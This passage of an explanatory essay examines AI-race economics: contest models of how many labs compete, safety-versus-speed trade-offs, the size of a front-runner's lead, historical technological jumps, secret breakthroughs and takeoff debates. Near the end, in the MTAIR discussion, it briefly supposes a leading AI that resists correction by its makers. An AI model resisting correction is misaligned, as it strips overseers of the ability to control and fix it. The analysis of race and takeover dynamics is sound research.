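In a standard model of contests, based on the economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 work, a team's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Each team maximises its expected profit. The best team stops adding effort before it drives out every other team, because each extra unit raises its chance of winning by less than the one before.

A team enters only if its cost per unit of effort is below a limit. This limit is the sum of all entrants' unit costs, including that team's, divided by one less than the number of entrants. The example below applies this textbook rule to four hypothetical teams competing for a $100 billion prize.

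| Team | Unit cost | Chance of winning | Spending | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 52% | $24.9 billion | $27.4 billion |
| B | 1.2 | 43% | $24.5 billion | $18.4 billion |
| C | 2 | 5% | $4.5 billion | $0.2 billion |
| D | 5 | stays out | 0 | 0 |

C enters because its cost of 2 is just below (1 + 1.2 + 2)/2 = 2.1. D stays out because its cost of 5 is well above (1 + 1.2 + 2 + 5)/3, or about 3.07.

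C is barely in the contest, and if every team also had to pay a fixed cost of $1 billion, it would drop out unless the prize were worth more than about $440 billion. But with no fixed cost, ten teams with identical costs would all enter, each spending $9 billion for a 10 per cent chance of winning. Many teams can therefore compete for a single prize if they have similar costs and entry is cheap.

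The number of competitors also depends on how much luck affects who wins. In a stricter model, the all-pay auction, the team that makes the most effort always wins, and typically only two teams stay active, in this case A and B. Each varies its effort at random, because the other could narrowly exceed a predictable level, and A wins about 58 per cent of the time. C would have to outdo both of them while paying twice as much as A for each unit of effort, so it stays out. More than two teams may stay active if several are tied for the second-lowest cost. AI research involves some luck, so the lottery model is probably closer to reality, but the field could shrink to two teams if compute reliably decided the winner.

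### How teams trade safety for speed

Armstrong and colleagues take the number of teams as given and ask how dangerous the race becomes. In their model, described earlier, the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. The result depends on the number of teams, *n*, and on their enmity, *e*. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

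Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *μ*, so a higher *μ* makes skill matter more relative to cutting safety. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the added danger affects the outcome only if that team wins, which has a probability of 1/*n*, so a team with more rivals has less reason to be careful.

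If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. If everyone's capability is public, the front-runner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. These formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Highest capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
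|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Lower enmity makes every case in the table safer, and ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge of them. But making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own, as in the two middle rows. Extra teams usually add danger. The one exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Going from two teams to five then cuts the risk from 3 to 1 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to come first among five.

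Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They think dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, where the new teams also forgot one another's capabilities. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2019), in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, object that Armstrong's model doesn't let teams change their strategies during the race. They propose a model with repeated rounds, in which teams choose between safe and unsafe development and earn money from intermediate products. They also suggest that a race with many teams might narrow to the strongest two.

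### Newer models with more players

Many recent models still have exactly two players. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally advanced firms pause when their AI is slightly too advanced to be safe, but race when it is far too advanced. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two players based on the United States and China, but acknowledges that companies and smaller states may take part in the real one.

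*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race with different numbers of laboratories. Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable, while safety research always gets 5 per cent. A faster laboratory has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake. In the main version of the model, each laboratory accounts for an equal share of the total danger. As the number of laboratories grows, each one's share shrinks, so it has less reason to slow down.

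In Gan's model, when two laboratories compete, each uses 11 per cent of its compute for capability research, takeoff lasts about 28 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With three, each uses 50 per cent, takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. With four, each uses the maximum of 95 per cent, takeoff lasts less than 15 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 per cent. Gan chose the model's settings to reproduce the figures for three laboratories, which come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. None of these figures is an estimate of the real danger.

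The result also changes if each new laboratory adds its own danger instead of taking a share of a fixed total. Laboratories may then slow down as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which range from one laboratory to five. Merging laboratories would help in either version, though for partly different reasons.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. They also find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it might as well try to win.

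In Naudé and Dimitri's model, a team that stays out neither gains nor loses, so no team enters if it expects to end up worse off. But if rivals could cause a disaster that also harms firms outside the race, a danger that would deter a lone developer may not deter one with rivals. For example, if a firm's rivals have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would cost the firm $50 billion, staying out costs it $10 billion on average. If its entry would barely change that danger, and its chance of the prize is worth $4 billion more than its effort costs, it expects to lose about $6 billion by entering, so it does better to enter. If no other firm were racing, and its own project carried the same danger for the same gain, it would do better not to start, because it would then lose nothing.

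### Unlimited prizes, uncertain costs, copying and alliances

The four-team example assumes that everyone values the prize equally. If D valued it five times as highly as the others, its cost relative to the prize would fall from 5 to 1, the same as A's. D would then enter, with about a 38 per cent chance of winning, and C would drop out. There would still be three competitors, but a government desperate not to lose would have replaced a more efficient company.

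A player that values the prize almost without limit would accept almost any cost, so only its budget or physical limits could keep it out. It might also accept enormous danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

The teams in the example also know everyone's costs. In their 2013 paper, Armstrong and colleagues noted that AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Such a team may enter because it overestimates itself, or because trying is the only way to find out how good it is. The field could then start much larger than the model predicts and shrink as some teams discover that they are like team D.

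Copying lowers followers' costs. If D could use the leaders' published methods to cut its unit cost from 5 to 2, it would enter and C would stay in. But copying also gives teams a reason to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost. In the extreme case Gan considers, every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, so none can get ahead and all slow down. In practice, laboratories publish later and leave things out, which preserves some of the reward for being first.

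Alliances can reduce the number of competitors, but the members may disagree about whether to form one. If B and C merged and kept B's costs, their combined expected profit would rise by about $2 billion because they would no longer compete with each other, but their chance of winning would fall from 48 to 45 per cent. Two firms would probably merge on those terms, but two states that cared only about winning would ally only if doing so made their research cheaper or better.

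A leader can also make a deal with a rival to keep it out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader has a reason to keep its promise because the follower can otherwise start racing again. When the rewards for being first are high, the pact works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too large nor too small.

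### Do spending and entry in 2025 and 2026 fit?

In 2018, Naudé and Dimitri thought that about half a dozen teams could seriously compete for AGI. They noted that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning. Their number was a reasonable guess, but patents were a poor way to predict which firms would compete. Of those three firms, only Google was among the nine developers with a model within about ten months of the best one in June 2026.

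In the strict version of the model, only the best team and any tied with it would take part, so nine is far too many. The lottery model allows nine only if they are very similar, because under its entry rule the least efficient team's costs can be at most one-seventh above the average of the other eight. Export controls alone seem to have created a bigger gap, since Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia cost roughly twice as much as a typical site for the same computing power. Copying may have offset this gap for some Chinese developers.

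More likely, the nine are not all competing for the same prize. Z.ai's yearly spending on research compute was about a forty-fifth of Anthropic's total spending in 2025. The two figures don't cover the same things, but if effort were proportional to spending, Z.ai would have about a 2 per cent chance of winning even with Anthropic as its only rival. Selling cheaper models is a more plausible reason for its spending than a small chance of dominating the world. A government may also support a developer that will never lead, because it wants AI that no foreign power can switch off.

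The near-tie between OpenAI and Anthropic looks more like the two-team auction, but Meta's behaviour doesn't fit that model. After the disappointment of Llama 4, Meta started again instead of dropping out, which it could afford to do because of its advertising business.

The economic models may therefore be better at predicting who will try to lead than who will stay in business. If the cost of leading keeps rising, some developers may stop trying to reach the frontier but go on selling AI models a few months behind it. They would keep their staff and data centres, and could try for the lead again if a new method made leading cheaper.

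## Does a crowded field make a surprise breakthrough less likely?

When more projects are searching for a breakthrough, one is likely to succeed sooner, so the breakthrough may arrive before the world is ready for it. But a second project is also likely to succeed soon afterwards, which shortens the first project's lead, and a decisive strategic advantage depends mainly on that lead.

### The gap between first and second

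Suppose several equally good projects are looking for the same breakthrough and share nothing with one another. Each has the same small chance of finding it every day, however long it has been looking, just as someone rolling a die is no closer to a six after ten failures. The time each project takes then follows an exponential distribution. Suppose also that a project working alone would take four years on average.

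With *n* projects, the chance that somebody succeeds on a given day is *n* times as high as with one project, so the first success takes 4/*n* years on average. The other *n* − 1 projects are then still as far from success as they were on their first day. The next success therefore takes another 4/(*n* − 1) years on average, which is the winner's expected lead.

| Projects | Average wait for first success | Average lead over second | Chance the lead exceeds a year | Chance that someone succeeds within a year and then leads by more than a year |
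|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 4 years | 78% | 31% |
| 3 | 16 months | 2 years | 61% | 32% |
| 5 | 10 months | 1 year | 37% | 26% |
| 10 | 5 months | 5 months | 11% | 10% |
| 20 | 2.4 months | 2.5 months | 1% | 1% |

With two projects, the winner's lead lasts twice as long on average as the search that produced it. The last column combines both effects. A third project slightly raises the chance of an early breakthrough with a long lead, because the earlier breakthrough more than makes up for the shorter lead. Adding projects beyond three lowers that chance. Luck also makes the lead vary widely. With five projects, it averages one year but exceeds three years about one time in twenty.

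Leads are shorter if success takes many steps rather than one lucky breakthrough. Suppose two projects each need four years on average to succeed. If success takes a single breakthrough, the average gap between them is 4 years. If it takes four steps averaging a year each, the gap falls to about 2.2 years, because bad luck on one step tends to cancel good luck on another. With sixteen steps averaging three months each, the gap is about 1.1 years. Whether AI advances through rare insights or many small improvements can therefore matter as much as the number of competitors.

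### Copying, unequal projects and shared ignorance

Real projects learn from one another. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that if many developers can easily replicate an advance, another laboratory soon catches up with the first. If copying takes six months, roughly as long as followers have taken to match the leaders' released models, no lead can last longer than that. The average lead is then 5.6 months with two projects and 2.3 months with twenty, so adding eighteen projects shortens it by about three months, compared with almost four years without copying.

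Real projects are also very unequal. Suppose that one large project would take four years on average and nineteen small ones are each a twentieth as likely as it is to succeed on any given day. Together, the small projects are about as likely to succeed on a given day as one large rival. If the large project wins, its average lead is 4.2 years. If all twenty projects were as likely to succeed as the large one, the winner's average lead would be 2.5 months.

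Finally, all the projects may be waiting for the same discovery. Suppose it must come from another field, as a new kind of chip would, and takes three years on average to arrive, and that each project then needs another year on average to use it. Five projects would produce the first success after about 3.2 years and twenty after about 3.05, so the extra fifteen would bring it forward by only about two months. The first project's average lead over the second would be three months with five projects and under three weeks with twenty. But if one project made the discovery itself and kept it secret, the others would still be waiting when that project succeeded.

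If twenty projects all follow the leader's research plan and the plan is wrong, they are little more likely than a single project to find a breakthrough, and an outsider with an unfashionable idea could beat them all.

More researchers may not speed up the search much. Anders Sandberg, in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), thought it unlikely that 10,000 people researching for one year could beat 1,000 people researching for ten, because some experiments can't begin until others have finished. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that forecasts of very rapid progress need to consider how much research effort people can use at once, as well as how much they can afford. A twentieth laboratory may therefore bring the first success forward by less than the simple model predicts.

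### Does a large industry leave any secrets?

These calculations assume that some discovery would put its finder far ahead. In a series of written debates in 2021, Paul Christiano argued that few such discoveries remain in large, well-searched industries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that AI could be an exception.

Christiano argued that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that the more valuable a goal looks, the more people work towards it. Once an industry is large, its researchers have probably tried most of the easy ideas with big effects, so the next big improvement will probably need many smaller ones. The Wright brothers were able to leap ahead partly because few people were working on powered flight, since the first aeroplanes were worth so little. By the time aircraft mattered to the economy, many firms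 were improving them. Christiano expected progress in AI to become smoother as the field grew.

He also expected profits from weaker AI to give early warning. If a project could raise $10 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could probably have raised $5 billion six months earlier to train one that merely transformed the economy, and made a fortune in the meantime. Other investors would notice and put their own money into AI.

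Yudkowsky agreed that useful inventions often take a lot of work, but he thought Christiano's argument needed several further assumptions. The work might not take billions of dollars, and weaker versions of an invention might not be worth much. Some inventions need only 20 or 200 people, and a core research team often gains little from growing beyond about 50. Laws and slow adoption could also keep weaker AI from earning enough to attract many competitors.

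Yudkowsky's main examples involve thresholds. In a nuclear reactor, each atom that splits can cause others to split. If every 1,000 splits cause 999 more on average, the reaction dies out, but if they cause 1,001, it grows from 1,000 splits per round to about 22 million after 10,000 rounds. The two reactors could be almost identical. Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence may have a similar threshold, since chimpanzees share most of their biology with humans but have never built a spaceship. A rival with 95 per cent of the winning design might then have much less than 95 per cent of the winner's power.

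Christiano replied that evolution did not select for the ability to build spaceships, whereas AI developers deliberately try to make their systems useful, so they should find a crude version of any very valuable ability early. He also thought that present and future AI differ in degree, and that ordinary improvements could close the gap.

Rob Bensinger, another participant, objected that competition cannot reveal a fact of nature that nobody has discovered, so even a perfectly run industry could be surprised. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought that because sudden leaps are rare elsewhere, it made sense to start from a low probability of one in AI, such as 5 per cent, and raise it only for a reason specific to AI. He did not count human-level intelligence as such a reason, because he saw no obvious reason for it to be a turning point in the technology.

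AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, shows how hard this dispute is to settle. In 2014, Bostrom had estimated that Go programs would beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent rate. AlphaGo took two years, which put it about eight years ahead of that trend. Yudkowsky considered the win a surprise and recalled that skilled forecasters had given it only a 20 per cent chance. Readers who checked the records of two forecasting sites found that both had put the chance at about 65 per cent. But those forecasts came after DeepMind had announced a victory over the European champion, so the forecasters already knew that the trend had broken.

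Christiano's explanation is that very few people had invested in Go programs before DeepMind did, so the leap happened in an uncrowded part of a fairly crowded field. One commenter saw the same difficulty in aviation, where many people were building balloons and airships when the Wright brothers began, but few were working on aeroplanes. If defenders of Christiano's view can choose the boundaries of a field after each surprise, they can always say that it was empty. Christiano answered that such surprises account for a very small share of all technological progress, a claim historians can check.

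Since 2021, companies have earned billions of dollars from AI that cannot take over the world, and investors have put large sums into the field, which fits Christiano's expectations about money. Yudkowsky's threshold, if it exists, has not been reached yet, so years of steady progress are only weak evidence against it.

### How often technologies jump

The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuities, sudden jumps that it measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* cites the ratings of chess programs, which jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress.

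Leaps of more than about ten years' worth of progress seem to be rare. AI Impacts had verified about five and knew of several other likely cases, but had not finished its investigation. Nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors were among them. It did not calculate what share of technologies make such leaps, so its "extremely low base rate" is a judgement. It also excluded measures that start from zero, because the first scooter, for example, would count as an infinite leap in the number of scooters.

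AI Impacts then considered reasons why AI might be an exception. The most important one for small projects is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm, which a few people could find without a huge budget. AI Impacts found this argument weak because people have invented many simple things, yet large leaps have been rare. It would change its mind given strong evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that very simple inventions tend to cause leaps.

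Another argument is that small technical gains might suddenly bring huge rewards. In AI Impacts' example, guns become a hundred times as useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. If today's bullets travel at only 100, manufacturers have good reason to spend heavily on reaching 500, until the extra cost uses up most of the extra value. The first fast gun is therefore much better but also much more expensive, so value for money rises smoothly even though the speed jumps. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they were a leap in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in destruction per dollar.

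This reasoning is less reassuring when actors are competing for power. A weapon that costs a hundred times as much and does a hundred times as much damage does no more damage per dollar, but the only state able to pay for it still gains an advantage. The argument also requires people to see the threshold in advance. If nobody knows that 500 metres a second is the threshold, nobody spends extra to reach it, and whoever gets there first gets the whole gain.

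AI Impacts also argues that software being easy to copy can make an existing leap in AI much bigger but doesn't cause one by itself. A new music player can spread to millions of computers, but most of them already have one that is nearly as good. Similarly, if human-level AI replaces slightly weaker AI on the same chips, the total change is small.

The group considers the whole question open, and its analysis predates today's language models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from more recent evidence. It says that sudden, broad improvements in algorithms are rare but cannot be ruled out, and stresses how little data there is. It also says that a new idea may take years to improve performance, partly because developers must adapt it to existing hardware, and that some ideas bring larger gains with more training compute.

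That last point affects who benefits from a surprise. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, one side of a debate held that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop. A critic replied that the three largest advances under discussion all began at tiny scale. If the critic is right, a small team could find an important idea, but a large developer that heard about it would gain more. The small team could keep its advantage only by keeping the idea secret and obtaining chips before anyone else worked it out.

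A rich project could cause a smaller surprise with money alone. If the compute in frontier training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, a state that secretly trained a model with ten times the compute of the largest known run would be about a year and a half ahead of the trend. A hundred times the compute would put it about three years ahead. That is still well short of AI Impacts' ten years, but a few years might be enough for a decisive advantage.

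### When hardware is the limit and when an insight is

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a popular forecast that cheap computers as powerful as the human brain would soon lead to human-level AI. They considered whether people might already know how to write the software and lack only the hardware, or might have plenty of hardware but still lack the necessary ideas.

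If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest computer anyone can afford. Its makers will have little computing power left for extra copies, so further growth will depend on getting more hardware. If ideas are the limit instead, computers will keep getting cheaper while researchers search. By the time someone finds the missing idea, there will be far more hardware than one AI needs. Shulman and Sandberg call this surplus a hardware overhang. The successful project could immediately use it to run many copies, or a faster or larger version.

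For example, suppose that a computer that can run one human-level AI costs $1 billion today and that its price halves every two years. If the software is ready now, only a few organisations can afford to run it, and an organisation with $1 billion can run only one copy. If the software takes another twenty years, the computer will cost about $1 million. Thousands of organisations could then try to write the software, and a successful one with $1 billion could run about a thousand copies on the first day.

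Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would lead to a gradual and predictable takeoff if it came early and a sharp one if it came late. He thought it was hard to argue consistently for a takeoff that was both late and gradual. A late breakthrough would be especially dangerous because years of disappointing results would leave most people unprepared, and the large reward for being first would tempt developers to neglect safety.

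The argument was about speed, but it also bears on how many projects can compete. If hardware is the limit, few can, and outsiders can estimate their progress from the computers they buy. Many can compete if the limit is an insight, and a project's size is then weak evidence of how close it is to success.

High barriers to entry therefore leave fewer projects that could produce a surprise breakthrough, but also fewer rivals able to respond to one. In the first table, cutting the field from twenty projects to three increases the average wait for a breakthrough from 2.4 months to 16 months, and the average lead from 2.5 months to two years. A government that restricted chips to prevent surprises could make each remaining surprise more dangerous. After a breakthrough, the rivals that matter most are those with enough hardware to use the idea once they learn it, even if they could never have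 found it themselves.

Frontier AI in 2026 looks closer to the hardware-limited case, since the leaders spend most of their money on compute. Sixteen of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discussed what might hold back AI that does its own research, and eleven of them mentioned compute. Others mentioned creativity, and two thought that telling good ideas from bad ones would be harder than producing them. If AI systems produce many plausible ideas, developers will need more chips to test them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that a shortage of chips for experiments would slow research less if better AI could substitute for more of those experiments.

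However, Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case assumes that the first human-level AI leaves its makers with no spare computers. That is less likely now, because training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy. A developer that has just finished training could use the same chips to run many copies. AI Impacts responds that those chips would otherwise have been running slightly weaker models. This response holds if the new model is only slightly better than the last one, which is what the two sides disagree about.

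### Breakthroughs kept secret

An advance can be gradual inside a company and still look sudden to everyone else. Suppose a company's best model improves steadily by 14 points a year on some index. If the company releases a new model every three months, the public sees steps of 3.5 points. If it releases nothing for eighteen months and then releases its best model, the public sees a leap of 21 points.

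A firm that expected AI to take over its research might have several reasons to keep its best model secret. It could use its chips for research instead of serving customers. It might fear that a foreign state would steal the model, or that news of a breakthrough would make competitors work harder. It might also want to avoid a panic that led the government to shut the firm down or take control of it. Or the government might demand secrecy for military reasons.

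A surprise breakthrough is easier to achieve through software than through hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that developers can use improved AI systems for further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Outsiders can see a new data centre long before it opens, and data centres show how much compute a firm has. But a better algorithm needs no new building, so outsiders can't learn what a firm has achieved with its compute by watching its data centres.

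Companies also have strong reasons to publish. Investors want to see growing sales before they pay for the next data centre, and a well-known product helps a company recruit. Employees might alert the public if they thought their employer was doing something dangerous. A crowded field adds pressure to publish, because customers who can't buy the best model from one company will buy a slightly weaker one from another. But it also means more competitors to hide from, which makes secrecy more attractive to a company that no longer needs the customers.

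A common objection is that any very large gains would go to the largest developers, since they have the most chips and researchers. If only one or two firms could make a breakthrough, governments would know which ones to watch, and two firms are easier to supervise than fifty. This is a good reason to doubt that an unknown start-up will suddenly dominate the world. It is less reassuring about the leaders, because governments could know where a breakthrough is likely to happen without knowing when it has happened. The objection also depends on hardware remaining the limit, and it would be much weaker if a single insight that required little hardware were enough.

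### What happened on the tests in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent around the test's release in March 2026. The foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* reports 30 per cent for that Anthropic model in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from the foundation, reports 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's new model in September.

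The jump from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent is weak evidence of a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, even though nobody could have extrapolated it. The test was only six months old and scores had started near zero, so there was no earlier trend to break. Scores on a difficult test can also rise sharply while the underlying skill improves steadily. If every game requires ten correct decisions in a row, an AI that makes each decision correctly 60 per cent of the time wins 0.6 per cent of games. With 80 per cent accuracy it wins 11 per cent, and with 95 per cent accuracy it wins 60 per cent.

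Part of the apparent leap also depended on the software around the model. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models. Still, the difference suggests that a change far cheaper than a new training run can sometimes greatly improve what an existing model can do. If such improvements are common, a project with access to a frontier model could cause a surprise without training its own.

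The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, looks much smoother. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a two-point gain represents about seven weeks of progress. A ten-year leap would be 140 points, more than three times the rise from GPT-4 in 2023 to Astra in 2026.

Astra was close to the trend. Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* gives it a score of 167, which is 5.7 points above the 161.3 that GPT-5.5 Pro reached in April. That gap equals about five months of progress, and Astra arrived between four and five months later. Its result on one test seemed to be a sudden jump, but on the index, which averages many tests, it was at most a month or two ahead of the trend, even allowing for small changes between editions.

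However, an average can hide an important jump in a single ability. If the score on one of fifty equally weighted tests rose from zero to 100 per cent, the average would rise by only two percentage points. Epoch AI's calculation is more complicated, but it has the same weakness. A sudden breakthrough in hacking or weapons design could change the balance of power while the index stayed on its usual trend.

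Anthropic and OpenAI, which had been almost level at the top of the index in June, achieved the ARC-AGI-3 scores. This fits the view that large gains go to the largest developers. Although the speed of the improvement was hard to predict, it was not surprising that it came from these two companies.

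## Would the front-runner's lead grow or shrink during takeoff?

A front-runner's lead in time is how long a follower needs to reach the front-runner's current level. Its lead in capability is how much better its AI is than the follower's. When progress speeds up, the first can shrink while the second grows. Suppose AI improves by 10 points a year on some scale and a follower is 5 points, or six months, behind. If both then improve by 60 points a year and the gap stays at 5 points, the follower is only one month behind. If the follower instead stays six months behind, the gap grows to 30 points.

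### Takeoffs of days, months and decades

Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between rival projects. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group as Katja Grace's summary, gives his three takeoff speeds as minutes to days (fast), months or years (moderate), and decades or centuries (slow). He looked at the gaps for six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The second country followed the first by about 49 months for the fission bomb, about 36 months for the hydrogen bomb, 4 months for satellites, 1 month for human spaceflight, 4 months for intercontinental missiles, and 60 months for missiles with several independently aimed warheads.

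If each project had led to a takeoff lasting a week, none of the six followers would have started its own takeoff before the leader finished. Three would have if takeoff lasted a year, and all six would have if it lasted ten years. Bostrom concluded that two projects are very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that several probably would go through a slow takeoff at the same time, and that a moderate takeoff could go either way.

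Technological gaps between leaders and followers have generally shortened over history. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years. But a modern secret can still last for years, even when using it doesn't require a factory. In the early 1970s, British intelligence knew two of the main ideas behind public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Academics published those ideas in 1976 and 1978.

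Two projects can also be in takeoff at the same time without finishing close together. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and the follower starts six months after the front-runner. Each AI takes nine months to reach the "crossover", where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and only three more to become far more intelligent than people. The front-runner therefore finishes in month twelve, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Its lead in capability becomes enormous even though it stays six months ahead.

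In the discussion under her summary, Katja Grace noted that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests others are improving about as fast as the front-runner. In Bostrom's example, the front-runner would then have only the last three months to pull away by its own efforts.

Copying could narrow the gap, but Bostrom thought a follower might need months to switch to a better approach even if it could watch the front-runner closely. One reader asked why a government with that much access wouldn't simply run the front-runner's code. Another answered that the government might take a while to accept that its own approach would lose, and that the code might suit only the front-runner's hardware. Such delays would matter little if takeoff took years, but they could last through an entire week-long takeoff.

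Bostrom also expected copying to become harder as the gap widened, because a follower with outdated technology may be unable to use the leader's latest improvements. If an AI did its own research, competitors would also have no unhappy employees to hire away.

### Growth in one project or across the economy

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether such rapid growth would happen inside one project. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction of a "fast, local increase in capability", which would take weeks or hours and produce an AI much smarter than anything else around. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, he thought many people would improve many technologies over decades or centuries, each building on the last, as steam engines built on gears and railways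 on steam engines.

Hanson thinks "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many separate mental tasks. To out-innovate the whole world, a small project would need better software for thousands of those tasks at once, and if it kept its improvements to itself, it would lose the income from selling them. He accepts that better software helps people write better software, but it helps people outside the project as well as those inside. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, each project's share of the total stays the same. Hanson, who had been an AI researcher for nine years, said in a passage Grace quotes that he had never seen the choice of overall design make a huge difference compared with getting many details right.

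Yudkowsky answered that some feedback is much stronger than the kind Hanson had in mind. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky 2008) describes a man with a salary of $100,000 who buys a bond paying $500 a year and spends the $500. His income rises once, by half a per cent. If he kept reinvesting the payments, it would grow exponentially. Yudkowsky thought that chip designers who use computers are like the man with one bond. Giving them computers from ten years in the future might shorten the doubling time of computing power from eighteen months to seventeen.

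He then supposed that the designers were themselves programs running on the chips they design. The first doubling would take eighteen months. They would then think twice as fast, so the next would take nine months and the one after that four and a half. Mathematically, computing power would become infinite after three years. Yudkowsky said that physical limits would prevent this, that a long stretch without discoveries could stall the process, and that the scenario was unrealistic. Hanson replied that a loop in which each improvement helps the next doesn't have to accelerate, and that Yudkowsky had not said how strong the effect must be to count.

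The chip example supports a fast takeoff better than it supports a local one. Yudkowsky imagines the entire economy running on the new chips, so every firm speeds up together. One project can pull away only if the strong feedback starts inside it and its rivals can't buy, copy or rediscover what started it. Yudkowsky's main concern, however, was a better-designed mind rather than a faster one, and a single project might have that better design before anyone else.

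The two views can also be combined. The notes in Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describe gradual progress until AI is slightly below human level, then a sudden takeoff once it crosses some threshold. They suggest why Paul Christiano might still not expect a decisive advantage. The runners-up would have AI almost as good as the leader's, so they could fight back and would soon reach the leader's present level, although the leader would be further ahead by then. How well they could defend themselves would depend on how quickly slightly older AI became useless against the newest.

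### What would concentrate AI, and what would spread it

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) broke this disagreement into smaller questions. Its *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021) considers whether AI that can do almost all economically useful mental work would be "distributed" among many systems of similar power or concentrated in a few projects. It sets aside the case where someone deliberately gathers most of the world's research into one project.

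A discontinuity in AI progress would concentrate AI at first, because one project would presumably get there before the others. High fixed costs could also concentrate AI, even if progress were smooth, since few projects could pay them. If more chips greatly improve AI, a leader can widen its lead by spending its profits on chips.

Trade in components would shrink the lead. Suppose one project develops software that makes an AI better at planning. If the software works in any AI, other projects can buy it and soon catch up in planning. But if it works only in the AI it was built for, the project can sell only use of the whole system.

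Three other factors depend more on the speed of takeoff. The first is imitation, which spreads AI if copying a successful project is easier than making the original discovery. A fast takeoff may let the leader make new discoveries before followers have copied the old ones. The second is secrecy. A project has more reason to keep an innovation secret when it gains more from using it in research than from selling it, and rapid growth makes research more valuable. The third is that leaders may absorb or eliminate their followers. MTAIR's researchers think this is more likely in a race, or if the leading AI resists correction by its makers.

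They don't think speed alone is enough to concentrate AI, because progress could accelerate evenly everywhere. But they expect a fast takeoff to speed up AI research more than the rest of society, which would make it harder for others to react. They say the size of this effect is highly uncertain.

The table gives MTAIR's reading of four positions.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
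|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity around human level, apart from self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
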